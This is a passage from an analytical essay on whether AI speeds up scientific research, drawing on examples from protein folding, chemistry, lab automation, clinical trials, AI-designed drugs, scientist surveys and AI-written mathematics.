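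In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more likely that human experts guided the search more than Anthropic's description suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

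Even if Claude found the pattern independently, the finding is weaker evidence that people overlook what is in their data, because according to Mestre his group had noticed the enzymes but had not yet published. The group also did not spend all four years looking for one pattern, so Claude did not do four years of work in 21 hours.

Anthropic does not know what the system does, so the hardest part may still be ahead. The company's first experiments, which people carried out, suggest that the system might be programmable like CRISPR. Finding out will take more laboratory work. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

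### AlphaFold as evidence for both sides

AlphaFold is the most successful example so far of computation replacing experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape. Biologists usually know the order of the amino acids long before they know the shape, and AlphaFold predicts the shape from that order. Google DeepMind trained the 2021 version on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured. The system also compares related proteins from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so the comparison gives clues about which parts are close together.

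The organisers of a 2020 contest tested AlphaFold 2 on proteins whose measured shapes they had not yet released. Its predictions were typically off by about one ten-millionth of a millimetre, less than the width of a carbon atom.

People who think intelligence is the limit can point to the 200 million protein structure predictions that Google DeepMind has since made public. More than three million scientists have used them, according to *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* by Kohli (2026), who leads Google DeepMind's science programme. Measuring all these structures at $100,000 each would have cost $20 trillion, but the predictions saved far less than that because nobody would have paid to measure most of them.

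People who think data are the limit can point to the 170,000 structures. At the same price per structure, they cost about $17 billion, and biologists had been collecting them since the 1970s. Kohli himself lists this supply of data among the reasons the problem suited AI.

A much better reasoner might have predicted protein shapes without the measured structures, since the physics of folding is known. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of twelve small proteins from physics, using a supercomputer they had built for the purpose. Most proteins are larger and fold much more slowly, so simulating them this way takes too much computation. AlphaFold avoided that computation by learning from the shapes of proteins that had already folded in nature, which experimenters had measured.

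Biologists still need to measure protein structures, even with AlphaFold's predictions. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and his colleagues compared these predictions with data from 102 protein crystals. Many matched closely, but some were wrong in places with high confidence scores. They concluded that biologists should treat the predictions as hypotheses. The 2021 version produced confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, partly because many of the others have no fixed shape.

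AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Kohli says researchers are still learning to predict how proteins change shape and what they do in the body. Both matter for medicine, because a drug often works by holding a protein in one of several shapes.

Protein design shows how much uncertainty remains even with good structure prediction. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes asking two of the company's models to design proteins that would stick to 15 targets. Overall, more than 20% of the designs worked, but the rate varied from 90% for one target to zero for another. If a fifth of designs work, a laboratory that tests 14 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. If none work, testing more will not help, and a laboratory may not know which is true until it has done the tests.

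### What costs too much to calculate

In principle, chemists could replace many experiments with calculations, because quantum mechanics, the theory of how electrons and atoms behave, determines how molecules react. Kohli notes that its laws are well understood but that simulating them takes a great deal of computation.

The most exact method considers every way of arranging a molecule's electrons among the places they can occupy, which chemists call orbitals. There are about 2.4 billion arrangements for 18 electrons in 18 orbitals, and about 80 billion billion for 36 electrons in 36 orbitals. A caffeine molecule has 102 electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations, which need less computation but are less accurate.

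| Method | Increase in cost when the molecule doubles in size | Typical error in the energy of a reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Every arrangement of the electrons | About 35 billion times (from 18 electrons to 36) | None, except from the choice of orbitals |
| Coupled cluster, the usual standard for accuracy | 128 times | About 1 kilocalorie per mole |
| Density functional theory, the most widely used | About 8 times | Often 2 to 5 kilocalories per mole |

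Errors this small still matter because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy needed to start it. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole makes the predicted speed wrong by a factor of about 5, and an error of 3 makes it wrong by a factor of about 160. With the larger error, a chemist could not tell from the calculation whether a reaction would take an hour or nearly a week, but she could find out by mixing the chemicals.

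With a thousand times more computing power, a chemist using the standard form of coupled cluster could study molecules only about 2.7 times larger.

Better ideas could help more. Chemists have already found shortcuts that greatly reduce the computing time coupled cluster needs for large molecules, and an AI might discover others. It could check them against more exact calculations on small molecules, without a laboratory. So the computing time that simulations need is one of the limits that intelligence is most likely to reduce.

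AI systems can also learn to imitate the calculations. Google DeepMind trained a system called GNoME on materials whose properties researchers had mostly calculated with density functional theory. It proposed 2.2 million new crystals and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. Kohli describes this as equivalent to about 800 years of progress.

That comparison treats predictions as finished discoveries. GNoME is much faster than the calculations it approximates, but it reproduces their errors, and even a stable crystal may be impossible to make or have no use. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals by the time Google DeepMind published its results in 2023, which is good evidence that many of the predictions are right. But the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the predicted crystals in 2024 and found little evidence of materials that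 were new, credible and useful.

### When thinking is enough

Weather forecasting has the conditions that let computation replace physical tests. Meteorologists know the laws that govern moving air, have decades of detailed measurements, and can check every forecast simply by waiting a few days. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, an AI system trained on 39 years of weather records, could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It was more accurate than the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures tested.

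Other fields can manage without one of these advantages if the others are strong enough. AlphaFold's developers lacked the computing power to calculate folding from the laws of physics, but they had plenty of measured structures and a reliable way to check predictions. Mathematicians need no measurements, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

Known laws are also less reliable outside the conditions in which people have tested them. Newton's law had worked well for Uranus, far from the Sun, but it was not accurate enough for Mercury, where the Sun's gravity is much stronger. Le Verrier could not have known this in advance. An AI that has learned from thousands of similar molecules may be wrong about an unfamiliar one for much the same reason.

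Predicting whether a new kind of drug will damage the liver is much harder than forecasting the weather. Nobody can calculate it from the laws of physics, because it involves too many processes in the body, and biologists do not understand all of them. Few earlier drugs may resemble the new one, and companies often keep their failures private. Tests on cells and animals miss some of the drugs that harm people. An AI system can still help chemists discard the molecules most likely to be dangerous, but a company has to test the rest in patients to find out whether they are safe.

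## How far laboratory work and clinical trials can be sped up

A company testing a new drug spends only part of its time waiting for patients' bodies to respond. It also waits for a factory to make the pills, for hospitals to find volunteers and for officials to read its applications. Some of these delays are much easier to shorten than others.

| Cause of delay | Examples | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
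| Physical or biological waiting | Cells divide, mice grow up, a disease gets worse | Cleverness, if someone finds an earlier sign of the result or a way to skip the step |
| Scarce equipment | A queue for a microscope or a telescope | Money, or a cheaper design |
| Manual labour | Pipetting, feeding animals, recruiting patients | Money for staff, and robots if the work is repetitive |
| Permission | Ethics reviews, contracts with hospitals, drug approval | Reform, or more staff at the agencies |

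More money does little to shorten the wait for biological processes, though it lets a laboratory start more experiments at once. Better methods can help more, for example by reducing the number of generations of mice an experiment needs, even though the mice grow no faster. Moving a mutation from one strain of mice into another used to take ten generations of crossing, or about two and a half years at roughly three months per generation. In the 1990s geneticists began testing the DNA of each litter and breeding only from the pups that already carried most of the second strain's genes, which cut the work to about five generations. Today biologists can often use CRISPR to make the mutation directly in embryos of the strain they want, and have the mice within months.

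### From one human genome to millions

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read human DNA, began in 1990 with a budget of about $3 billion and a 15-year plan. Scientists cut the DNA into pieces, used bacteria to copy them, and read the copies in stretches of several hundred letters. Technicians did much of this by hand at first. In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to finish sooner with a machine that read 96 samples at once and needed little supervision. The public project bought the same machines, and both groups announced drafts in June 2000.

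The Human Genome Project declared its version complete in April 2003, two years early, although about 8% of the genome was still missing. Machines could then read only short pieces of DNA, and much of the missing DNA was so repetitive that nobody could tell how the pieces fitted together. Scientists published the rest in 2022, after engineers had built machines that could read much longer pieces.

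The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that reading one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. Newer machines read millions of pieces of DNA at once and copy the DNA chemically, which avoids the wait for bacteria to grow. In 2021 a team led by Stanford University read a patient's genome in just over five hours.

Genome sequencing is a clear example of a slow laboratory process becoming fast. The first human genome took 13 years, mostly because the machines were slow and needed a lot of labour. Better machines were faster and needed less labour. A forecast that assumed the methods of 1990 would not improve would have been far too pessimistic.

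Drug development did not speed up as much as DNA sequencing did, as Scannell points out in Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*. Sequencing had been slow, but it was not what held up most new drugs.

### What robots can do in a laboratory

Robots should help most where manual labour causes the delay. In 2023 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported on its A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and X-ray the products. Software chooses the recipes, identifies the products from the X-rays, and tries another recipe if too little of the target material has formed. In 17 days the A-Lab tried 355 recipes for 58 materials, or about 21 recipes a day. Its builders reported that it had made 41 of the materials, all of them new.

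A few months later, a group including Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and Robert Palgrave of University College London argued that the A-Lab had not made any new materials. The A-Lab had been trying to make crystals in which each metal has its own fixed positions. The critics thought the metals had probably mixed at random in about two thirds of the claimed successes, which would make the products known compounds. The two kinds of crystal can give very similar X-ray patterns, and the software had not distinguished them. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

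The robots saved labour regardless of who is right about the crystals. The weak step was interpreting the X-rays, which is cognitive labour, so a better AI system might have avoided the dispute. Such a system would have had more trouble with the 17 materials the A-Lab failed to make. The team blamed 11 of those failures on reactions that were too slow. A chemist can sometimes get round a slow reaction by starting from different ingredients, but someone has to find out which ones work.

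A more recent project connected an OpenAI system to robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories. The microbiologist Anirban Mahapatra describes it in Hindustan Times. The AI generated recipes for making a protein in a test mixture, the robots tried them, and the AI used the results to generate more. After six rounds covering more than 36,000 reaction conditions, the estimated cost per gram of protein was 40% below the study's benchmark.

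The AI tested about 6,000 conditions per round, far more than a person could have mixed by hand. With a hundred times as many robots, it could have tested 600,000, but it would still have had to wait for one round to finish before planning the next. The task suited robots unusually well because the reaction needs only a tiny amount of liquid and a machine can measure how much protein it produces.

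Animal experiments are much less suited to automation. Cameras can watch mice in their cages and machines can deliver food, but people still do the surgery, take most of the samples and decide whether an animal is too ill to continue. A committee also has to approve the experiment before it starts. Many animal experiments are slow for reasons unrelated to labour. To find out whether long-term use of a drug might cause cancer, companies have traditionally given it to rats for two years, which is most of a rat's life.

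Since 2022, international guidelines have let a company ask to skip the two-year rat test by arguing from existing evidence that it would add nothing useful. An AI system could help make that argument, but only because regulators have agreed to consider it and earlier companies have run enough of these tests to show when one is unnecessary.

### How long clinical trials take

According to Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023), developing a drug takes 12 to 15 years on average from start to finish. Testing in people takes up most of that time. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, calculated the following averages for 2011 to 2020.

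| Stage | What it is for | Average time | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Checking safety and finding a dose, usually in 20 to 100 people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | Seeing whether the drug seems to work, in up to several hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Comparing it with a placebo or another treatment, often in 300 to 3,000 patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
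| Regulatory review | Deciding whether to allow its sale | 1.3 years | 91% |

The stages add up to 10.5 years, and about 8% of the drugs that enter phase I reach the market.

Many of the trials themselves are much shorter. According to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), a phase I trial takes several months and a phase II trial takes up to two years. The trade group's averages are longer because they include the time companies spend between trials, when they analyse results, raise money, make more of the drug and apply for permission. (The FDA also says that only 25% to 30% of drugs pass phase III, which conflicts with the trade group's count and probably comes from older data.)

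Amdahl's law also limits how much AI can speed up drug development. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight more for trials and review. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the total falls from 12 years to nine, which is only a third faster. Even if AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take eight years.

Suppose AI also doubles the share of drugs that succeed in trials, from 10% to 20%. If companies start testing 100 drugs a year, 20 of them will eventually reach the market instead of 10, but each will take as long as before.

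Patients with a particular disease may still get a treatment much sooner if a larger share of drugs succeed. If companies start testing one new drug for that disease each year, and 10% succeed, they will on average have to start ten before one works. The tenth starts nine years after the first and takes eight years, so patients wait 17 years. At a 20% success rate, they wait 12. If companies must instead learn from each failure before designing the next drug, and each failure takes six years, the same improvement cuts the average wait from 62 years to 32.

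Better success rates are more valuable than faster discovery. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), by Andreas Bender, Scannell, David Shaywitz and others, modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage of development. Raising success in trials, especially around phase II, helped most (Shaywitz, *AI in Drug R&D*, 2026). But much AI work goes into finding molecules that bind to a given protein, because that is what the available data cover. Chemists already know of more than a million biologically active molecules of this kind, while only a few thousand drugs are on the market.

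Most drugs that fail do so because they do not work well enough. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, compiled by Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, cites a study in which 57% of failures were due to poor efficacy and 17% to safety. A drug may fail because it acts on the wrong protein, does not reach the right tissue, or was tested on the wrong patients.

Careful thinking can prevent some of these failures. After most of its drug candidates failed between 2005 and 2010, AstraZeneca began to demand much stronger evidence on each of these points before it tested a drug. The share of its candidates that got through phase III rose from 4% to 19%. This is a small sample from one company, which also cut its number of projects, but it suggests that better reasoning could raise success rates substantially.

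### Could trials take a year?

In an interview early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked to Amodei that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei answered that he expected trials to go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast".

Ruxandra Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, published by Asimov Press. She attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, although it was Patel's, but her main objection applies to Amodei's position too. She says he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even with an excellent drug, a company must still recruit patients, ship supplies to hospitals, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to run its course.

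In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. This is partly true, because smaller effects take more patients to detect. A simple trial needs roughly 16/d² patients in each group to detect a drug's effect reliably, where d is the average effect divided by the standard deviation of the patients' results. If d is 0.2, a small effect, the trial needs about 400 patients per group. If d is 0.8, it needs 25. A trial of a drug that works four times as well therefore needs a sixteenth as many patients, and hospitals can recruit them much sooner.

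A strong effect doesn't shorten the time each patient has to take a drug before the result is clear, and it doesn't help much with safety testing. However well the drug works, a company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000.

The cost of trials can hold back drug development even when most trials succeed. Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which makes bones break easily. Researchers can test drugs on rats whose ovaries they have removed, and the results predict the effect on people so well that about 84% of phase III trials succeed. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage trials. Even high-risk patients seldom break a bone, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

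The obvious way to shorten a clinical trial is to measure something that changes sooner, such as bone density. Doctors call this a surrogate endpoint. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density for this purpose. She attributes the delay to obstacles outside the science: different companies held the data from past trials, nobody had much reason to pay for a measure that every competitor could then use, and the approval process was slow and unclear.

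If regulators accept surrogates such as tumour shrinkage too easily, they may approve drugs that are little better than existing ones. Mahapatra mentions KRAS, a protein that drives many cancers but is so smooth that chemists could find nowhere for a drug to attach. In 2013 chemists in California reported a pocket in one mutant form. Amgen first gave its drug for that mutation, sotorasib, to a patient in 2018, and the FDA approved it in 2021 because tumours had shrunk in 36% of 124 patients. In a later trial, sotorasib held back tumours only about five weeks longer than chemotherapy, and patients did not live noticeably longer. The FDA asked for another trial. An AI system might have found the pocket decades sooner, but it could not have predicted how long patients taking the drug would live.

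Surrogates also affect which drugs companies try to develop. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that companies invested 112% more in blood cancers, where the FDA usually accepts surrogates, than in solid tumours, where it accepts them about half the time. The two groups of cancers differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the shortage of osteoporosis drugs. If AI makes drugs easier to design but trials stay slow, the additional drugs may mostly be for diseases where trials give results quickly.

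Small early trials may be easier to speed up. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most of them, and the company only has to notify the regulator. Teslo reports, from informal interviews with people in the industry, that trials there start treating patients about twice as quickly as in the United States. The FDA normally has only 30 days to object to a first trial, so most of the time saved probably comes from simpler preparation. Faster early trials could also provide more of the human data that AI models need, since they have been trained mostly on data from cells and animals.

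Amodei and Teslo disagree less than her reply suggests. In the same interview, he said he worried that AI would discover drugs so quickly that the approval process would "get jammed up", and he called for reform. He expects good drugs to make much of the current process unnecessary, while she thinks most of the work will remain unless the rules change.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines show how quickly a vaccine can be developed when governments remove as many delays as they can. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna, working with government scientists, settled on the design of its vaccine two days later.

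| Step for Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing it from the genome | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and getting permission to test them | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Small trials, until the large one began | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| The large trial, until the first results | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
| Final checks and emergency authorisation in the United States | 16 November to 18 December | 32 |

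The design took less than 1% of the 342 days, so a perfect AI designer could have saved at most two days. That speed depended on years of earlier experiments on a related virus, MERS, from which government scientists had learned how to keep the spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise.

Before the Covid-19 vaccines, the record for developing a vaccine was about four years, set by the mumps vaccine in the 1960s. US government funding removed much of the usual delay. It paid for factories and large trials before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so Moderna did not have to finish one step before paying for the next. Regulators gave the vaccines priority, reviewed data as it arrived, and let the companies overlap stages.

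Biology limited how much Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine trial could be sped up. Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and the company began counting infections two weeks after the second. The FDA also wanted at least half of the volunteers to have two months of follow-up after their last dose. Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers might have given an answer sooner, but regulators would first have had to accept the risk to healthy people.

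The vaccine also supports Amodei's point about drugs that work well. Of the first 95 volunteers to fall ill, 90 had received the placebo, which was enough to show that the vaccine worked. But cases accumulated quickly only because Moderna had 30,000 volunteers in the middle of a pandemic. A trial of the same size for a vaccine against a rare disease could have taken many years.

Scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s and still have no vaccine, despite spending a great deal of money on research. They do not know how to produce an immune response that would reliably prevent infection. Better reasoning might help them work out how, but they would still have to test their ideas in people.

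After authorisation, the vaccine still had to be distributed. Amodei said in his interview with Patel that getting it to everyone took a year and a half, according to a Cockatoo transcript.

The FDA has since tried to speed up the development and review of ordinary drugs. In 2025 it introduced vouchers for some companies, promising them a decision in one or two months instead of ten to twelve, and announced plans to replace many animal tests with computer models and human cells. In early 2026 its leaders said they would normally accept one main trial of a new drug instead of two.

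Faster reviews and requiring one main trial instead of two may save less time than they seem to. A faster review cuts less than a year from a process that takes about ten. Companies often run their two main trials at the same time, so dropping one mostly saves money and reduces the number of patients needed. It also raises the risk of approving a useless drug. By the usual statistical standard, such a drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial, but only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two out of two.

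### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), the best-known count of trial results, found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase I, well above the industry average. Only about 40% passed phase II, about the same share as for other drugs, according to IntuitionLabs.

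We would expect this if AI has become good at designing safe molecules but not at predicting which ones will cure a disease. The phase II figure is very uncertain, though, because it comes from only ten molecules, four of which passed. The true rate could easily be 15% or 70%. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but that few of the companies' medicines have got beyond phase II.

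Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, which causes scaly patches on the skin, is the closest to approval. Takeda, a Japanese drug company, bought it for $4 billion from Nimbus, the biotechnology company that developed it. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two phase III trials, 61% and 52% of patients on zasocitinib improved by at least 90% within 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on a placebo. In a third trial, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for a rival pill, Sotyktu. The FDA is due to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

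BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* credits AI with designing zasocitinib, but Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations to design it, and people disagree about whether that makes it an AI drug. AI also didn't have to work out how to treat psoriasis, because Nimbus knew which protein to target. Sotyktu already blocked that protein, TYK2, and doctors had used it since 2022. Shaywitz reports Koller's view that AI is getting good at designing drugs, but often for the wrong targets.

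Zasocitinib also shows that little of the delay comes from waiting for the drug to work. Takeda began its main phase III trials in late 2023 and will have waited more than three years for a decision, although doctors can measure the drug's main effect in 16 weeks. Some of that time went on following patients for longer to look for side effects. But recruiting patients, analysing data and preparing the application also took time, and AI or reform could probably shorten these steps.

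Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, doubts that AI will make much difference to the most expensive parts of clinical trials. He expects it to help with statistics and writing documents for the FDA, but not with negotiating contracts and enrolling patients at hundreds of hospitals.

A good design does not guarantee safety either. Schrödinger, whose simulation software helped Nimbus design zasocitinib, stopped developing one of its own cancer drugs in August 2025 after the drug killed two patients.

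Rentosertib is a stronger test of AI, because AI chose the protein to target as well as designing the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills patients within a few years. The drug blocks a protein called TNIK. According to the doctor leading the drug's current trial, nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* gives the results of a phase II trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

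These results are promising but far from conclusive, because each group had fewer than 20 patients and the margins of error overlap. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a larger trial that will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. The first patient received the drug in September 2026, so there are no phase III results yet.

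DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç* reports that Insilico finished early discovery work in 18 months after testing only 78 molecules, and was ready to test the drug in people in less than two years instead of the usual four or five. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that the trial's leader expects approval three to four years after phase III starts, if all goes well. Since Insilico began the project in about 2019, patients would get the drug in 2029 or 2030. The project would have taken ten or eleven years, even with AI saving about three years at the start.

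## What AI has changed in research so far

AI saved Insilico about three years at the start of its lung-disease project, but testing the drug in people still takes up most of the project's time. In September 2026, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT published a study of whether scientists in other fields face the same problem.

### A survey of scientists

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights*. They also analysed conversations with Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and catalogued more than 2,600 specialised scientific models such as AlphaFold. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average, they estimated that it saved them almost 7 hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

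*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. And 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The later stages also include work other than experiments. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that physical experiments or data collection held up nearly a quarter of the scientists, and about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

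Checking the AI's work uses up some of the time it saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If a scientist's work used to take 40 hours a week and now takes 33, she can do about 21% more in the same time. If checking takes a quarter of the 7 hours saved, she can do only about 15% more.

OpenAI has studied its own users in a similar way, though its study has not yet been peer reviewed. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company analysed 580,000 messages from 1,819 researchers and surveyed 251 scientists. The surveyed scientists thought ChatGPT made them about twice as fast at research tasks, and 45% said they had to set aside time to check or correct its answers.

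Scientists could be working twice as fast with AI but saving only 7 hours a week if it helps with only part of their job. Tasks that used to take 14 hours a week might now take 7, while the other 26 hours of work stay the same. By Amdahl's law, even an AI that did those tasks instantly would make a scientist only about 1.5 times as productive.

Both studies come from companies that sell AI, and both rely on scientists' own guesses about how long their work would otherwise have taken. Codreanu and colleagues recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract people who use AI more than most. The researchers in OpenAI's study had signed up for a free version of ChatGPT.

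Only some of the 15 million Gemini conversations are about scientific work. Software picked these out of a general sample of users' conversations. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, points out that Google's data have not been independently audited and leave out paid and business use.

The survey suggests that many scientists now get ideas faster than they can test them. Codreanu and colleagues did not measure the quality of those ideas, but Codreanu told Gamble he suspects that many are worth considering.

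*Conjecture Machines*, which Google DeepMind published two months earlier, describes the same shift. It divides research into having ideas, searching for the best solution, and validation, and argues that AI agents have made the first two much easier but have helped less with validation. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, writes many programs to solve a problem, scores them, and builds the next generation from the best. This works very well when a computer can calculate the score. But if the problem is to find a new catalyst, a chemist still has to make the best candidate and measure its performance to confirm that it works.

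Google DeepMind wants governments to open existing laboratories to people with hypotheses to test and to help pay for automated ones. More testing capacity would benefit the company by making its systems more useful. But it has also spent its own money on testing, building a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and funding outside scientists to test ideas from its agents. It would have less reason to do this if it expected better AI reasoning alone to remove the testing bottleneck soon.

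AI's effects also differ by field because it has replaced different methods. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) compares AI with older methods of analysis. In fields that depend on simulations, such as Earth and space science, AI often gives equally good or better results with much less computing. In fields that mostly used traditional statistics, AI more often gives better results by using more computing. A climate scientist may therefore be able to run many more simulations, while a scientist who relies on statistics may get a more accurate analysis of existing data.

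### The disowned paper on materials

A survey can't show whether AI leads to more discoveries. For about six months, people thought they had excellent evidence that it did. In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which reported that a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory. The company had supposedly given it to randomly chosen teams first, so that they could be compared with teams still waiting for it. Those with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

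The study claimed to measure new materials and patents in a working laboratory instead of time saved, which was almost exactly the evidence forecasters needed. It spread quickly, and *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), an essay from Google DeepMind, linked to it that same month.

In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be removed from the public archive where the student had posted it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who had earlier praised the work, said they had no confidence in it either. MIT did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy.

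The paper's other findings are as unusable as the 44% figure. For example, it reported that the best scientists gained most because they were better at judging which of the AI's suggestions to test. There is no reason to trust the data behind this claim, though it sounds plausible and would support the view that judgement becomes scarcer as ideas become easier to produce. The paper is therefore not evidence for or against AI helping materials scientists.

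### Beginners in a laboratory

The evidence is better on whether AI can help people carry out experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues report a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants attempted standard biology tasks, such as growing cells, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The trial was mainly designed to test whether AI might help beginners misuse biology, but the results are also relevant to ordinary research.

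Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five without it (6.6%), which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though this gap could also be due to chance. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

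The trial is too small to rule out a useful benefit. It shows, however, that access to AI was far from enough to make beginners competent laboratory workers, even though such models could already answer difficult written questions about biology. The beginners could ask what to do at each step, but they still had to learn to handle the cells and notice when something had gone wrong.

Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much more capable. A newer model might identify a mistake from a photograph or suggest a procedure that tolerates more error. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so it is unclear how much has changed.

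Experienced biologists think the protocols that AI writes still leave out too much. Infobae quotes Ross King, a computational biologist at the University of Cambridge, as saying they are more like recipes. Google DeepMind says that AI models lack the craft scientists use to coax a cell line into growing. It hopes that laboratories will write some of this knowledge down in files that AI agents can read. That should help with the parts of the craft that scientists can put into words, but some of it is manual skill.

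If AI can't easily pass on bench skill, laboratories will need either trained people or robots to test its ideas. In Jones's model, bench tasks stay in h, the share of today's human work that people still have to do, until robots can take them over. The trial is weaker evidence of how much AI helps biologists who already have the skill, because they may only need to know which experiment to run.

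### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematics is the best field for seeing how much AI can speed up research that needs no laboratory. If physical experiments are what limit AI in other fields, AI should speed up mathematics much more.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, one copy running continuously could produce 372 results in about seven weeks, not counting failed attempts. A mathematician who needed two weeks to check each result would take about 15 years to check them all.

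A computer can do part of this checking. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough that a program can confirm each step follows from the ones before. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had such a formal proof. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives a figure of 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. Both figures probably refer to much the same proofs, since 42% of 372 families is about 156.

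The results without formal proofs are less reliable. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a wrong sign that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that relied on it. OpenAI withdrew all three within a day and revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

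So far, mathematicians outside OpenAI have mostly offered first impressions and found errors rather than confirmed the results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted said the papers include solutions to hundreds of open questions but did not endorse the solutions. The papers include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. Specialists normally take months or years to accept a result of that importance.

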